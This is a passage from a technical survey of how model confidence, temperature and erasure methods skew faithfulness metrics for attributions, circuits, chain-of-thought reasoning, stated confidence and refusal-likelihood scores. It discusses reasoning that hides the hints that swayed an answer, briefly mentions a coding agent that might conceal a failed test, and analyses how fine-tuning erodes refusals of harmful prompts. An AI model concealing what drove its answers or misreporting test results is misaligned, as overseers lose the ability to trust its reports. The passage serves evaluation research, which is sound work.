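| 4 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 3.3 |

Unlike plain comprehensiveness, the normalised score keeps rising as the model becomes less confident. It divides the fall in confidence from removing the highlighted words by the fall from emptying the whole input, and at high temperatures the second fall shrinks faster. Subtracting the score for random words doesn't remove this dependence on confidence, since the difference doubles between temperatures 0.5 and 1. The scaled-attention result for the SST classifier still shows that its highlights matter more than random words on both datasets. But lower confidence could also widen the lead over random words, so its growth from 0.20 to 0.31 is weaker evidence that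 the highlights became more faithful.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by p(x) alone. For a confident model p(x) is close to 1, so dividing by it barely changes the score, which stays at 0.12 in the example at temperature 0.5. The empty-input divisor, p(x) − p(empty), can be unstable when the two probabilities are close. If p(x) is 0.95 and p(empty) is 0.90, a fall in probability of only 0.02 becomes a normalised score of 0.40, and if the two are equal, the formula divides by zero.

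Dividing by the random score is the most sensitive option in the example. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, normalised by the empty input and then divided by the random score. On French tasks, average comprehensiveness was 1.51 times random for a French model and 1.06 times random for the multilingual XLM-R. They attribute much of this gap to how the two models split words into tokens, and an experiment gives this some support. Giving XLM-R the French model's tokeniser raised the score of attention-based explanations from 1.09 to 1.39, compared with 1.57 for the French model.

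Still, a new tokeniser can also change a model's confidence, and the comparison did not hold confidence fixed. The gaps also depended on the erasure method. Weakening each word in proportion to its importance, instead of removing it completely, nearly closed the French gap (1.095 against 1.099). For another pair of models, on Spanish tasks, the difference in sufficiency fell from 0.236 with 10% of the text highlighted to 0.027 with 50%.

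### Was it confidence, or the strangeness of the erased text?

The temperature example implies that if a model only becomes less confident, and deleting words doesn't flip its answer, normalised comprehensiveness should rise and normalised sufficiency should fall. The random scores moved that way in 7 of the 12 out-of-domain tests. In one other test, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose, as they would if the model became more confident. In the remaining four, both scores moved in the same direction. For the Yelp classifier on SST, one of those four, random comprehensiveness rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and random sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.41. A uniform loss of confidence can't explain that result in a two-way classifier with a neutral empty input.

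The seven matching cases are not conclusive, because another explanation predicts the same pattern. A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's probability may fall because the text is strange, whichever words are missing. If unfamiliar reviews are already harder for the model, erasing words from them may affect it more, which would raise comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency even for random highlights. This is an old objection to erasure tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalizes it as a requirement that an attribution method should rely only on altered inputs of a kind the model was trained to handle, and concludes that erasure methods fail this requirement.

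Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives good evidence that strangeness alone can change the random score by a large amount. Delaunay tested a small model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Delaunay erased words from 100 inputs, either by deleting them or by replacing them with "[MASK]", a placeholder the model had not seen in pre-training. Across four combinations of dataset and question type, the placeholder gave random highlights a comprehensiveness score between 50% and 98% higher than deletion did. The model's confidence in the full texts was the same in both conditions, so it can't have caused the increase.

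The placeholder also lowered the scores of good explanations. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the best method's comprehensiveness fell from 0.66 to 0.60, while the random score rose from 0.20 to 0.30. The method's lead shrank by about a third because of a choice unrelated to the explanation. *ICE* (2026) reports that scores in several languages also depend on how words are erased. It advises evaluators to use at least two ways of erasing words and to treat any disagreement between them as real uncertainty about the explanation.

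Scores may also differ because models rely on different amounts of the text. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two simple models that add up four inputs. One spreads its weight over the inputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) and the other concentrates it (0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0). The evaluator knows the exact importance of every input, so both explanations are perfect. Yet removing inputs one at a time and averaging the falls in output gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

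Edin and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. The highest comprehensiveness that any ordering of the words could reach was about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be close to perfect or quite poor, depending on the classifier. They list Chrysostomou and Aletras among eleven studies whose comparisons may mislead for this reason. The limits also vary between inputs, and the texts in the out-of-domain tests differ greatly in length. In Edin and colleagues' samples, the median text had 19 words for SST and 132 for IMDB, so highlighting 10% means about two words in SST and thirteen in IMDB.

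To correct this, they search for the best and worst possible orderings for each text and rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 between them. Rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful, but it usually preserved the ranking of methods within a model. The rescaled score is still computed from probabilities, so it accounts for differences in how many words a model uses but doesn't fully remove the effect of temperature.

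### Pruned and recalibrated models

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models to make them more efficient, and measured both faithfulness and calibration. They scored explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP, which erase many random groups of words and estimate each word's contribution from the results. Comprehensiveness mostly fell as they removed layers. They suggest that falling confidence was partly responsible, because a less confident model tends to have lower scores.

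That suggestion is plausible but doesn't always hold. In the temperature example, a drop in confidence doubles comprehensiveness if the model starts out very sure. The results are also too erratic for a simple explanation. On a test of film-review sentences, Llama-2 7B got 49.1% right, no better than guessing, whether it had lost 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers. The comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations, which can be negative in this version of the score, was 0.20, 0.23, 0.12, −0.01 and 0.25 respectively. Accuracy stayed the same, so it doesn't explain these swings. Confidence might, but removing layers also changes how a model processes the text, and the study did not separate the two effects.

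The cleanest way to separate them is to leave the model alone and recalibrate its probabilities. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, did this for classifiers of images and of tables of data. They started from a theoretical result about how much a set of features S helps a model to predict the correct label, compared with having every feature erased:

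predictive value of S = bias of the all-erased baseline + information that predictions from S carry about the label − calibration error of those predictions

Because of the last term, miscalibration on partly erased inputs makes features look less useful, even if the predictions carry just as much information. Erasing features can distort confidence, so strange inputs and misplaced confidence are not entirely separate explanations.

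Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete inputs, increased the worst calibration error on erased inputs in 9 of 16 combinations of model, data and erasure method. For one image classifier, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.31. Decker and colleagues instead fitted a separate temperature for each level of erasure, so an input with 80% of its features missing gets a different correction from one with 10% missing. This cut the same classifier's worst error to 0.008.

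The explanations seem to have improved too. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the three features that the original explanations ranked highest and retraining the model increased its loss by 24%. Removing the top three from the recalibrated explanations increased it by 33%. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the original model's probabilities for erased inputs. But it identifies features whose removal hurts a newly trained model, and the original model may have used different ones.

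These main tests measured retraining losses and the stability of explanations, not comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and they did not involve text. Recalibration would change both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose the correct temperature is 1 for full texts and 2 for texts without the highlight. In the running example, recalibration then lowers the probability after deletion from 0.73 to 0.62, which raises comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.36. The highlight is the same, so an evaluator who recalibrated one model and not another would create a spurious gain.

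### Probabilities or logits

The result of a faithfulness test can depend on whether the model's score is a probability or a logit, even when the model and the highlights are fixed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* allows either in its definition of the tests. The difference is greatest when the model is nearly certain. Delaunay gives the example of a patient's notes with two signs of an emergency, either of which would be enough. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

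Delaunay compared ordinary KernelSHAP with a version fitted to log-odds. Across four models, the log-odds version had significantly higher comprehensiveness when measured in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but no detectable difference when measured in probabilities (p = 0.61). The first result is partly expected because the method and the test use the same scale. Log-odds also still depend on temperature, and they give great weight to changes that hardly matter in practice. For example, a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 counts about as much as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50.

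The same choice arises when an explanation points to parts of the model instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a small set of internal components that researchers believe carries out a task. To test it, they disable everything else and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. One standard task is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the circuit in the original work on this task recovered 87% of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

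A ratio of logit differences has an advantage over a ratio of probabilities because, like the relative margin drop, it is the same at every temperature. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" over the other name by a margin of 4, and the circuit favours it by 3.48, which is 87% as much. If we consider only the two names, the circuit keeps 98% of the model's probability advantage over an even chance at temperature 1 but 89% at temperature 4, so the same circuit would look more faithful in a more confident model.

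But the logit difference ignores every other word. If disabling the other components lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, the circuit keeps its full score even if the model would now output a different word. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also points out that a circuit's logit difference can be larger than the full model's, so an average over many sentences can look right because overshoots and shortfalls cancel. KL divergence compares the two models' whole probability distributions and is never negative, so it avoids this cancellation, but it does respond to temperature.

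Circuit scores have a problem similar to the one with erased text. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, the score for the same circuit depended on whether the researchers disabled whole components or the connections between them, and on what they replaced the missing activity with. When they replaced it with an average over a reference set of sentences, the score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the set.

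## Faithfulness of written reasoning and of stated confidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model reads a list of symptoms, writes five steps about them and concludes that it is "almost certain" the patient has appendicitis. An evaluator might want to know whether the five steps led to the diagnosis or the model would have given it anyway, and whether "almost certain" matches the probability the model assigns to appendicitis. Researchers call both properties "faithfulness", but either can hold without the other, and confidence distorts the two measurements in different ways.

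### Truncating and corrupting the reasoning

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning drives their answers. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the final answer changed, as Bentham, Stringham and Marasović explain in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may be post hoc, meaning that it justifies an answer the model would have given without it.

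The outcome depends on how sure the model was at the start. Suppose two models answer a question with two options, and in both cases the reasoning adds 2 to the margin of the final answer:

| Model | Margin without reasoning | Margin with reasoning | Probability of final answer | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 6 | 0.982 → 0.998 | No |
| Unsure | −1 | 1 | 0.27 → 0.73 | Yes |

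Removing the reasoning lowers the unsure model's probability for its answer about 30 times as much as the sure model's. An evaluator would call the unsure model's reasoning faithful and the sure model's unfaithful, although the reasoning contributed the same amount of evidence in both.

A change of temperature can't affect the last column if each model always gives its most probable answer, but it can if the evaluator samples the answers. Suppose a model's reasoning has no effect on its answer, and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Two sampled answers will differ 72% of the time, so the reasoning will seem to matter a great deal. If the model instead gives one option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the answers will differ only 6% of the time.

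The verdict on the sure model is correct if "faithful" means that the answer depends on the written text, since the model would have given the same answer without it. But evaluators often want to know whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A model might work through the same steps internally before writing them down, and deleting an accurate description would then leave the answer unchanged. Bentham and colleagues raise this possibility for capable models, whose parameters may already contain the information that the steps spell out.

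### Accuracy as a confound

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler score:

unfaithfulness = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning

Researchers tested one family of models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that unfaithfulness was lowest at 13 billion and higher in smaller and larger models. They concluded that models produce faithful reasoning only at a certain level of capability. Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment with three families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One family showed a similar V-shaped pattern, with unfaithfulness lowest at 1 billion parameters. In the Llama 2 family, unfaithfulness rose with size from the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

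They suspected that the weakest models scored high for an uninteresting reason. A model that can't do the task but likes the letter A will choose A with or without reasoning. To allow for this, they divided by a measure of letter preference:

normalised unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / share of questions where the model, without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled

The V-shape became much shallower, but the new score was closely related to accuracy. The R², the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, rose from 0.025 before normalising to 0.740 after. Bentham and colleagues therefore warned against using the score to measure faithfulness.

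Part of this correlation probably comes from the normalisation itself, which divides a model's score by the share of questions on which it repeats its letter after the options are shuffled. That share can't exceed 1, so the division never lowers a score, but it raises capable models' scores more than weak models'. A capable model follows its answer to the new letter, so with four options it repeats the old letter only about a quarter of the time. Suppose two models both give the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions, but after shuffling the capable one repeats its letter on 30% and the weak one on 90%. Their normalised scores are 2.67 and 0.89, so the capable model appears three times as unfaithful even though reasoning changed the same share of answers in both.

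This makes the 0.740 weaker evidence of a link between accuracy and faithfulness but strengthens the case against the score. The study did not measure confidence. Accurate models are often more confident before they start reasoning, so either accuracy or confidence could explain why their answers don't change.

### Measuring the loss in logits

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a graded score, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD). They corrupt one reasoning step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and delete everything after it. They then compare the margin of the correct answer over its best rival with the margin after the intact reasoning:

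LD = (logit of correct answer − highest other logit) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

A score of 50 means that the corruption halved the margin. S, the typical spread of the model's logits, is meant to make models with different output scales comparable. But S divides every term in the second formula, so it cancels out. This leaves the relative margin drop from the guard-model example, which a constant shift in the margins can still change.

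NLDD therefore still depends on the starting margin. In the two-model example, losing the reasoning lowers both margins by 2, but NLDD is 33 for the sure model and 200 for the unsure one. Starting margins near zero produce extreme values. A fall from 0.1 to −0.4 scores 500, and Ye and colleagues exclude only margins below one millionth.

They tested three models on logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K), among other tasks:

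| Model | NLDD, logic puzzles | NLDD, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models got at least 99% of these questions right, so differences in accuracy can't explain why DeepSeek scored four times as high as Llama on the logic puzzles. The comparison did not hold starting margins fixed, so a difference in those margins could explain the gap.

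Gemma's negative score means that corrupting its reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and conclude that the reasoning was a post-hoc rationalisation. That doesn't follow, because the score would be near zero if the answer did not depend on the text, and the corruption changed the margin by half. Gemma may simply favour one of the two answers when its reasoning is cut short.

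The paper also reports that the step whose corruption does the most damage, which it calls the "reasoning horizon", consistently falls 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. But in its own table, only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall in that range, and the others run from 63% to 100%, so its advice that developers could in theory prune the last 15–30% of the reasoning is premature. The design also makes single steps hard to judge, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because a low score could mean that a step doesn't matter or that earlier steps had already settled the answer.

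### Confidence as the reasoning unfolds

Another approach leaves the reasoning intact and watches confidence change along the way. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, stopped models after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability of the answer the model eventually gave:

cᵢ = P(final answer | question and first i steps)

A rising curve suggests that the reasoning influenced the model's answer, and a flat curve suggests that the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began. The study also measured how often the final answer differed from the one the model gave before reasoning. Distilled models, which learn from the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The study concludes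 that distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning.

Distilled models change their answers after reasoning more often than instruction-tuned models do, but this comparison is less informative about faithfulness than it looks, because the distilled models started with much lower accuracy. On a five-option common-sense test, one distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 19% before reasoning, no better than guessing, and 86% after. An instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 87% before and 86% after. A random first answer will usually change, whatever the reasoning contains. The 67-point gain shows that the distilled model needed its reasoning, but the instruction-tuned model's stable answers don't show that its reasoning was a less accurate account of how it reached them.

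Uncertainty accounts for some of this difference in starting position. On the same test, the entropy of the first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.59 for distilled models and 0.14 for instruction-tuned ones. But on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the distilled models began both more confident and less accurate than the models trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled models had an initial entropy of 0.46 and an accuracy of 47–48%, compared with 0.72 and 71–73% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Adjusting only for confidence would therefore still leave a large difference in accuracy.

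Probability cannot exceed 1, so the curves can hide changes in a model that is already confident. The sure model in the earlier example moves from 0.982 to 0.998, which looks flat on a graph even though its margin grew by half. Sharp rises are also ambiguous. In distilled models, the probability often jumped on the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model needed all the reasoning, but the last step may simply have stated the answer.

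### Hints and random switching

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions something known to have influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version. The evaluator records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a hint toward an option picked at random from those the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Among the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer, the score is the share where the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

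Confidence affects which questions count, because the test scores only those where the hint changes the model's answer. A hint that adds 2 to the log-odds of an option will flip a near-tie, but not a question where the model's preferred answer leads by 6. A very sure model is therefore scored on a few questions that it found hard, and an unsure model on a much broader set. Two models can get different scores partly because they were scored on different questions.

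Some switches would have happened without the hint, especially if the evaluator samples the answers. Reasoning that leaves the hint out isn't unfaithful in those cases, because the hint had no influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the raw score by the fraction of switches to the hinted answer that random noise can't explain, a method from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues.

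Switches to options other than the hinted one give an estimate of that fraction. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 10. Random switching seems to send about 5 answers to each option, so the hint explains about 25 of the 30 switches, or 83%. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the raw score is 0.33 and the corrected score is 0.33/0.83 = 0.40.

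Such a correction matters in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study because they sampled answers from the distilled and reasoning models but always took the most probable tokens from the instruction-tuned ones. However, it removes only the switches that noise would have caused. It doesn't make the remaining questions comparable, since a weak hint can still change an unsure model's answer without changing a confident model's answer.

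Combining hints with confidence curves shows that reasoning can influence an answer without disclosing the hint, and vice versa. In some distilled models, the reasoning never acknowledged the hint but helped produce the hinted answer, whose probability rose step by step. In QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, the probability was high from the start and stayed flat even when the reasoning credited the hint. The distilled models would probably score better on a truncation test, and QwQ on a hint test.

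The method for detecting an acknowledgement can matter more than any of this. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning with a text-pattern search and with a language model as judge. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% with the pattern search, the highest of five hint types, but 53.9% with the judge, the second lowest. A pattern search can't distinguish reasoning that mentions a hint in passing from reasoning that says the hint affected the answer.

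### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a step from the text leaves the model's knowledge in place, so in 2025 Tutek and colleagues proposed removing the knowledge instead. They fine-tune the model until the content words of one reasoning step become unlikely, then ask the question again and require an immediate answer. If the answer changes, the step presumably expressed something the model uses even when it writes nothing down. This property is called parametric faithfulness, and testing for it could in principle show when a confident model's written steps match its internal ones.

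Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether the unlearning process changes answers by itself. They added two controls, which serve the same purpose as random highlighting for attribution methods. In the first, the model unlearned an irrelevant step of similar length from elsewhere in the dataset, with as little shared vocabulary as possible. In the second, it unlearned the real step with its words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the statement. The table gives the share of questions whose answer changed, averaged over four question-answering datasets:

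| Model | Real step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| Llama 8B | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 70B | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

On the 8B model, unlearning an irrelevant step changed the answer 61% as often as unlearning the real one. On the 70B model, the two changed the answer almost equally often, and on one dataset the irrelevant step changed more answers (29.7% against 25.0%). One model correctly chose eyeglasses as the best example of an object that refracts light. It changed its answer after unlearning the step about eyeglasses, but also after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

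Unlearning the irrelevant step did not work by accidentally erasing the real one, since it lowered the real step's probability only 11% as much as unlearning the real step did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues checked for general damage by asking each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset. In the controls, the models mostly kept more than 95% of their original answers.

That check is less reassuring than it sounds because the metric counts a question if unlearning any step, in any of five rounds, changes the answer. Reasoning with five steps gives 25 chances for a change. If each had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer, a rate that would pass the check, about 40% of questions would count. The rounds are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the rule helps to explain why longer reasoning scored higher in the real condition and in both controls.

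Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest subtracting the control from the original score, which leaves 14.2 or 11.6 percentage points for the 8B model, depending on the control. The result is better read as a lower limit than as a corrected score, because some questions that changed under the control may also depend on the real step, and subtraction removes them. If the side effect is equally strong in both conditions, the share that depends on the step could be between 14.2% and 36.3%. The shuffled control may also remove too much, because a model can partly recover a statement from its shuffled words.

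These results show that the intervention has a side effect. Low margins could explain it, since a slight change to a model's parameters can flip a near-tie whatever the model is unlearning. The lower rates in larger models would also fit this explanation if those models were surer of their answers. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not measure margins, so the explanation is untested here. One could test it by sorting the questions by their pre-unlearning margin and checking whether the changes in the controls were concentrated among the questions with the smallest margins.

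For the 70B model, they suggest instead that larger models have several internal routes to an answer, so blocking one changes little. They did not test this either. They also reused the 8B model's learning rates for the 70B model, so weaker unlearning could explain some of its lower scores.

### Detectors of unfaithful reasoning

Some researchers build detectors that label individual pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, rather than scoring a whole model. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared such detectors with human labels and found that accuracy was again a confound. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers. Only a language model acting as a judge did better, at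 0.782.

On wrong answers alone, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUROC fell to 0.679. On correct answers, the metrics reached 0.63–0.67 and the judge reached 0.830. A confidence score that only identifies likely mistakes could therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning on the full dataset, but checking right and wrong answers separately would show that it does not.

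Detectors have margins of their own. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, tested whether a detector keeps its verdict when someone paraphrases, reformats or translates the reasoning without changing whether it is faithful. They prove a lower limit on how often verdicts change, under simplifying assumptions:

rate of changed verdicts ≥ ½ × P(|m| ≤ γ|Δ|)

Here m is the distance between the detector's score and its threshold, Δ is the change in an irrelevant feature such as length, and γ is how strongly the score responds to that feature. The limit depends on how many scores lie close to the threshold, so a detector can rank most cases correctly and still be unstable if many of its scores are borderline.

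The paper's headline claim, that random variation between training runs causes over 80% of detector instability, holds for only one of the six detectors in its results. For that detector, training randomness accounts for 0.232 of a 0.282 rate of changed verdicts. For the other five, it accounts for 27–30% of the instability, so most of their instability came from changes to the reasoning.

Mohammad and colleagues' own detector, SIFT, changed its verdict in 10% of cases, compared with 25–31% for the other detectors, but it gave no verdict on about half of the reasoning. Their overall score is supposed to account for this by multiplying by the share of cases judged. A detector that judges 49% of cases can therefore score at most 0.49, yet the paper reports 0.72 for SIFT. This discrepancy makes the overall ranking unreliable but doesn't affect the theorem.

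### Does stated confidence match internal confidence?

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, study whether models sound as sure as they are. A language model rates how decisive each reasoning step sounds, from 0 to 1, so that "probably" gets a lower rating than "certainly". The researchers then estimate the model's internal confidence in the same step. With D for decisiveness and C for internal confidence, the faithfulness of a step is:

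F = 1 − |D − C|

The simplest overall score averages F over the steps of each answer and then over all the answers. Gani and colleagues point out that a model that is usually confident can do well on this mean just by always sounding decisive. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.95 in 90 answers and 0.35 in 10, but its wording has a decisiveness of 0.95 in all of them. F is 1 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, so the mean is 0.94, even though a reader could not tell from the wording which ten answers had low internal confidence.

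A conditional score corrects this by grouping answers into bands of similar internal confidence, averaging F within each band, and giving the bands equal weight. In the example, the two occupied bands score 1 and 0.4, so the result is 0.70. The original version divides the whole range from 0 to 1 into equal bands. Empty bands lower the score, so a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never fell below 0.6 would score well below 1. Gani and colleagues put the same number of answers in each band and weight each band by the range of confidence it covers, ignoring levels that the model never uses. Their version also gives 0.70 in the example.

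In practice the correction can make little difference. For a distilled DeepSeek model, with confidence estimated from token probabilities, it changed the score from 0.786 to 0.785 on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, and from 0.808 to 0.793 on a set of legal questions, so the bias it is meant to remove was small in both cases.

The correction also lets a model score well without varying how decisive it sounds. If a model's internal confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 and its decisiveness is always 0.75, the average gap is 0.075 and the corrected score is 0.925. Even if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75. The two main models in the study scored between about 0.65 and 0.79, which the paper describes as moderate faithfulness, but a model whose wording never varied could score as well.

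Correlations are more informative about whether the wording follows confidence, but they depend on how confidence is measured. Across whole answers, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a confidence estimate based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on resampling, which regenerates each step several times and counts how often the result agrees with the original. In one legal example, the model's reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.565. Its estimated confidence was 0.676 from token probabilities, 0.726 from a method that also uses internal activations, and 0.880 from resampling, which gave the same text faithfulness scores of 0.870, 0.747 and 0.615 respectively.

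The scale used to estimate confidence can also create a spurious gain or loss in measured faithfulness. The token-probability method averages the negative logarithms of the five highest token probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. Gani and colleagues chose 8 based on the range of values in early experiments. A raw value of 6.4 becomes a confidence of 0.80, but dividing by 10 would make it 0.64. For a step whose wording has a decisiveness of 0.80, faithfulness would then drop from 1 to 0.84 with no change in the model or its words. Changing the temperature would also alter the raw value.

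Training can change how decisive a model sounds, its internal confidence, or both. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on long written reasoning lowered its decisiveness on graduate-level questions from 0.959 to 0.584, while its internal confidence, estimated from activations, barely moved (0.911 to 0.925). Its corrected score fell from 0.884 to 0.642. Distillation had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B. The distilled version scored 0.785 on HLE, against 0.546 for the ordinary version, because it sounded more decisive and had lower internal confidence.

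The match between words and confidence is the property being measured, so the lower confidence isn't a confound in the usual sense. But if an evaluator reports only the combined score, readers can't tell whether the words or the probabilities changed. A good match also doesn't mean that a model's confidence is justified. The distilled DeepSeek model got 6.3% of the HLE questions right, yet its average decisiveness was 0.68.

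## Refusal likelihood and actual refusals

Chatbots often turn down harmful requests with stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Refusal scores use the probabilities of such phrases. Evaluators can check how well the scores predict refusals by letting the model reply and reading the result.

### The usual scores

The simplest score is the summed probability of refusal-opening tokens:

R = Σ P(t | prompt), over all refusal-opening tokens t

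Some researchers convert R to log-odds:

refusal log-odds = log(R / (1 − R))

Others choose one complete refusal and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

log P(refusal | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | prompt, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

For this last score, the evaluator feeds the refusal sentence to the model one token at a time and records the probability of each token, whether or not the model would have written it. The score is usually very low because the sentence has several tokens and the model can refuse in many other ways.

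Refusal likelihood scores take little compute because they need only one pass through the model, with no written reply to generate or judge. They are also continuous, so they can show changes that a small sample of replies would probably miss. Suppose the margin in favour of refusing a request falls from 8 to 4. The chance that the model complies rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, which over a million requests means about 18,000 harmful replies instead of about 300. An evaluator who sampled 20 replies from the weakened model would still have a 70% chance of seeing only refusals.

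Some methods also need a score with a gradient, which shows how a small change to the model's parameters would affect the score. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a refusal score for this reason. Neither a count of refusals nor a harm rating from another model has a usable gradient.

### Four harmful prompts

Suppose a model must either refuse or comply with each of four harmful prompts. Its margin for refusing is −4 on three prompts and +2 on the fourth. Fine-tuning then halves every margin.

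| Prompt | Margin before | Refusal probability before | Margin after | Refusal probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| D | +2 | 0.88 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Mean | −2.5 | 0.23 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The mean refusal probability rises from 0.23 to 0.27, and the mean log-odds also rise. But the model's more probable choice is the same on every prompt, so it still refuses only one in four. Halving the log-odds has the same effect as a temperature of 2, so the model has become less confident without getting better at recognising harmful requests.

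The mean rises here because the model mostly complies, and lower confidence moves every probability towards 0.5. If all the signs were reversed, the model would refuse three prompts out of four, and the same loss of confidence would lower the mean from 0.77 to 0.73. An increase in confidence can therefore look like a safety gain in a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

As with the coding agent that might conceal a failed test, users will see the change if the model samples its replies. At temperature 1, with 100 replies to each prompt, the expected number of refusals rises from about 93 to 109 out of 400. If the model always chooses its more probable option, users will see no difference. The developer could also sample from the new model at temperature 0.5, which would restore the old margins and refusal rate. An evaluator therefore has to compute the score at the temperature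 the product uses.

Even a real rise in the average chance of refusal doesn't make the model safer against everyone. On prompt D, the chance of compliance rises from 12% in the old model to 27% in the new one. A user who asks ten times therefore has a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful reply from the new model, up from 72% with the old one. The average rises because of prompts A, B and C, where a persistent user would almost certainly have succeeded with either model.

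All this assumes that the model's first choice determines whether the whole reply is a refusal. But a reply can open like a refusal and then comply, or a model can refuse in words that the score doesn't include.

### Higher scores without refusals

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They rewrote harmless instructions to make a model more likely to refuse them, guided by the log-probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." The model still gave no detectable refusal to 658 of 1,000 rewritten instructions. For those 658, rewriting raised the average log-probability of the refusal sentence from −24.5 to −8.4.

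As probabilities, these are about 1 in 44 billion and 1 in 4,300. The score rose ten-million-fold, but the sentence remained very unlikely to appear. Splitting it into parts shows where the rise came from:

| Part of the sentence | Original wording | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −11.6 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| "can't", after "I" | −10.6 | −4.5 | +6.1 |
| The remaining words | −2.2 | −2.5 | −0.2 |

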